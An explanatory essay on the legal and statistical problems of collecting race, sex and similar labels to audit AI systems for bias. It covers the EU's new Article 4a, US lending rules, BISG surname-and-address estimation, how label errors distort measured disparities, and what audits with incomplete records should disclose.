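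Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contained an exception. It allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and inserted a broader Article 4a. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and sets six conditions:

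- No other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be effective.
- The organization limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends.
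- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organizations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The legislators give the example of tools that score applications for public permits. The added organizations must meet the same conditions, but the article does not require them to look for bias.

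The move also changed when the permission applies. Article 4a belongs to a chapter that has applied since 2 February 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* dates the wider permission from then. The main duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, so developers can use the permission to prepare for them.

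The technical dispute affects whether a developer can meet the first condition. If invented job applications are enough to find and correct a model's racial bias, a developer would seem to have no right to use real applicants' race. A developer who needs to remove race from a representation can cite the proof by Lin and colleagues that inputs and targets do not determine what to remove. The other conditions make labels harder to reuse. A company that deletes its labels has to collect new ones when its applicants change, and the ban on access by other parties appears to prevent companies from sharing labels.

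A separate proposal would amend the GDPR itself. *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. The amendment was still only a proposal in mid-November.

### American lending rules

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a lender generally may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. Age is not on this list. A form may offer titles such as "Ms." and "Mr." if it states that choosing one is optional, so some applicants reveal their sex.

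A lender may ask the forbidden questions to test its own compliance. It must tell applicants that they don't have to answer and that it may not discriminate against them because of their answer or their refusal. This exception would help a lender audit a model, but it does not mention using the answers to train one. A credit-card company that wanted to train a discriminator on its applicants' sex would have no clear permission to collect the labels.

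CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires mortgage lenders to ask about ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age when someone applies to buy or refinance a main home. Applicants may refuse, but the lender must then record their ethnicity, race and sex, as far as possible, from their appearance or surname.

| Rule | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
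| EU special categories | Restricted | Restricted | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules |
| US consumer credit in general | May not ask | May not ask | May not ask | May ask |
| US mortgages on a main home | Must ask | May not ask | Must ask | Must ask |
| US small-business credit, covered lenders | Must ask about owners | May not ask | Must ask about owners | May ask |

Two rules from 2026 changed the surrounding law without lifting the general ban. The first, which took effect on 21 July, removed all references to disparate impact from Regulation B, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a policy can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a group, even if nobody intended the harm. A typical case is an income model that never receives the sex column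 but still selects far more men. The change probably gives lenders less reason to measure such gaps.

The courts may still overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a lawsuit against it on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

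The other rule covers lending to small businesses. In 2023 the CFPB had required banks to record how business owners identified their race, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, as Gillison (2026) reported for Reuters. The replacement keeps race, ethnicity and sex but requires less detail. Lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

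### Estimating race from surname and address

An organization that cannot ask people their race can estimate it. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), has three steps:

- Look up the person's surname in a Census Bureau table that gives the racial make-up of everyone with that name.
- Find the neighborhood of the person's address, and calculate what share of each racial group's national population lives there.
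- Multiply the two numbers for each group, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

With z as the person's race, the formula is

P(z | surname, place) = P(z | surname) · P(place | z) / Σ_z′ P(z′ | surname) · P(place | z′)

It assumes that within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

A hypothetical country has 200 million white people, 40 million Black people and 100 million others. One of its neighborhoods has 300 white residents, 600 Black residents and 100 others. Among people with one resident's surname, 60% are white, 35% are Black and 5% are other.

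| Group | Share of people with the surname | Residents per million of the group nationally | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 14.5% |
| Black | 0.35 | 15 | 5.25 | 84.7% |
| Other | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.8% |

This person has a 35% chance of being Black based on surname alone and a 60% chance based on neighborhood alone. The combined estimate is higher than either because Black people make up only 12% of the country, so each clue raises the probability above that baseline.

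*Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity and Associated Disparities* (Elliott et al., 2009) introduced the method and compared its estimates with the self-reported race of 1.9 million health plan members, finding a correlation of 0.76 and an AUC of 0.93. Native American and multiracial identities remained difficult to estimate. Even perfectly calibrated estimates leave many individual errors. For example, an auditor who labeled as Black everyone with the probabilities in the table would mislabel about 15% of them.

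Estimating the labels does not necessarily avoid the legal limits either. The GDPR restricts data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, as Wang and colleagues note, and an estimate of someone's race may well be such data.

### How errors in the labels distort disparities

Suppose that a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a gap of 20 points. An auditor estimates everyone's race. Of the people labeled Black, 80% really are Black, as are 5% of those labeled white. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the auditor will find these rates:

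- Labeled Black: 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 80% = 64%
- Labeled white: 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 79%

The measured gap is 15 points, because each labeled group contains members of the other.

Errors related to approval can instead exaggerate the gap. BISG identifies Black applicants most easily in mostly Black neighborhoods, where incomes may be lower. Suppose 500 Black applicants live in such neighborhoods and 50% of them get a loan, while another 500 live elsewhere and 70% get one. The lender also approves 80% of 4,000 white applicants. If the auditor labels only the first 500 people as Black and everyone else as white, the measured approval rates are 50% and 79%. The gap appears to be 29 points, although the true gap is 20.

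Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) studied both effects in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. Using public mortgage data, with location as the proxy for race, they found that assigning people a race only when its estimated probability exceeded a threshold generally exaggerated disparities. The size of the error depended strongly on the threshold.

They proposed counting each person partly in every group, in proportion to the estimated probabilities. This tended to understate disparities. For a given group, the measured approval rate is

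measured rate = true rate − E[Cov(membership, approval | proxy)] / P(membership)

where the covariance compares people with the same proxy values, such as the same surname and neighborhood. Imagine ten such applicants, five of them Black and five white. The lender approves two of the Black applicants and four of the white ones. Each person counts half towards each group, so both groups appear to have an approval rate of 60%, when the true rates are 40% and 80%. The method therefore cannot detect a lender who treats Black and white neighbors with the same surname differently.

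Estimated labels may also make removal less complete. A discriminator trained on BISG labels learns to recognize the surnames and neighborhoods associated with each race. Training the encoder against it would remove that information from e but could leave other signs of race.

### Missing answers and disputed categories

Asking people directly avoids these errors only if they answer. Wang and colleagues describe job applicants who withhold their gender in fields dominated by the other sex because they fear discrimination. The missing answers are then not a random sample. Suppose an employer hires 40% of men and 30% of women. Half of the women apply to teams that hire 20% of their female applicants, and the other half to teams that hire 40%. If every woman in the first half leaves the question blank and everyone else answers, the hiring rate among applicants with a recorded gender is 40% for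 both sexes.

The American mortgage rule reduces the number of blanks by having lenders fill them in, but a loan officer's guess can differ from the applicant's own description. Lenders also cannot see people who apply by post or through an online form without video, and they do not have to ask again if someone returns a postal form with these questions unanswered.

The categories are open to dispute. A mortgage lender may use five broad racial categories or a longer list with subcategories, and applicants may choose more than one race. The 2026 rule on small-business lending dropped the subcategories, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. It also dropped the question about LGBTQI+ ownership and accepts only "male" or "female" for an owner's sex, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Revised Section 1071 Rule*.

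Broad categories can hide unequal treatment of the groups within them. If a lender approves 40% of applicants from one Asian community and 80% of an equal number from another, the combined rate for "Asian" is 60%, which may match everyone else's. A representation with no information about the broad category could still distinguish the two communities.

The right category to label also depends on the harm being studied. Wang and colleagues cite Gender Shades, a study of facial analysis that recorded skin type because racial labels vary between places and over time. For a system that detects toxic language, they suggest that dialect may matter more than race. A legal audit may still need race, because race is the category the law protects.

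### Audits with incomplete records

An audit should at least report how many people have no label. Suppose an employer considers 1,000 applicants and records the sex of 800. It selects 200 of the 400 applicants recorded as men and 160 of the 400 recorded as women, a gap of 10 points in favor of men. It also selects 100 of the 200 applicants whose sex is unknown. If those 100 were all men and the 100 rejected were all women, the true selection rates would be 60% for men and 32% for women. In the reverse case, they would be 40% for men and 52% for women. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 28 points in favor of men to 12 points in favor of women.

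New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools, already makes employers publish this count. The audits must also compare selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these (Tomar, 2025, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*), but the city's rules let auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the people in the audit data.

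Tomar used American Community Survey data to test how missing labels affect an audit that recommends one of five training methods. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. But repeating the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%, so the changes in the first test can't be attributed to missing labels alone.

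This result offers limited reassurance because Tomar hid labels only from the training methods and used the true labels to measure fairness and choose between methods, which an organization with incomplete records could not do. The reruns also used different samples of people, which makes the recommendations less stable.

The same experiments showed that reporting results separately by race and by sex can mislead. One method sets a different decision threshold for each group to equalize error rates. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or sex, it widened a gap between groups defined by both race and sex, or lowered accuracy in the worst-served of those groups. The rate for reruns of ordinary training was 55.0%. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst-served group, so the method mostly achieved equality by making predictions worse for everyone. An auditor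 who rejected versions that lost more than one point of accuracy would have discarded nearly all of these cases.

Tomar proposes that every audit disclose nine things, in three groups:

| Question | What the audit should report |
|---|---|
| What did it compare? | All candidate methods; the rule for choosing between them; which candidates made identical predictions |
| How reliable is the comparison? | How much the results change in a rerun with all labels; how many labels are available; whether some groups are missing more than others |
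| Who bears the cost? | Gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and white men; accuracy in the worst-served group; which group that is and how often it changes |

These disclosures require no further demographic data. They make an incomplete audit easier to interpret, but they cannot reveal a disparity among people whose group nobody recorded.

### The privacy objection

Supporters of collection argue that nobody can protect a group that the records do not identify. NCRC, an American coalition that campaigns for fair lending, criticizes the 2026 small-business rule on these grounds. The rule removed loan prices and details about the businesses. NCRC argues that regulators and others could have used both to check whether similar businesses got the same terms when their owners differed in race or gender. Steptoe says that dropping the pricing and denial-reason data reduces lenders'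 exposure to fair-lending claims.

The objection to collecting labels is that the records expose people to harm. A lender who does not know an applicant's religion cannot deliberately reject the applicant because of it. Once a record exists, an employee may misuse it, a thief may steal it, or a later government may demand it. According to National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities asked in January 2026 that using such data to counter bias remain strictly necessary, narrow in scope and well protected. The final text of Article 4a kept the strict necessity requirement.

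Not asking people their race protects them less than it might seem to, because surnames and addresses, which BISG uses to estimate race, already reveal a great deal about it. A model can use the same information to treat racial groups differently, and without labels the people checking the model cannot see that it does. The objection to collecting labels is stronger for religion or sexual orientation. Ordinary business records may barely reveal these, so collecting labels could create a danger that did not exist before.

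Privacy law can also help people expose unfair treatment. In disputes over working conditions, Uber drivers have used their right under the GDPR to see their own data (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Turki cites a European Trade Union Institute study, according to which the proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken such rights for all workers in the EU.

Labeling a voluntary sample, stored apart from business records and deleted after use, would expose fewer people than labeling everyone. Some removal methods need only a small number of labels. But small samples are least accurate for small groups. Measuring a group's selection rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 of its members. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, an organization would have to survey roughly 10,000 applicants to find that many, even if everyone answered.
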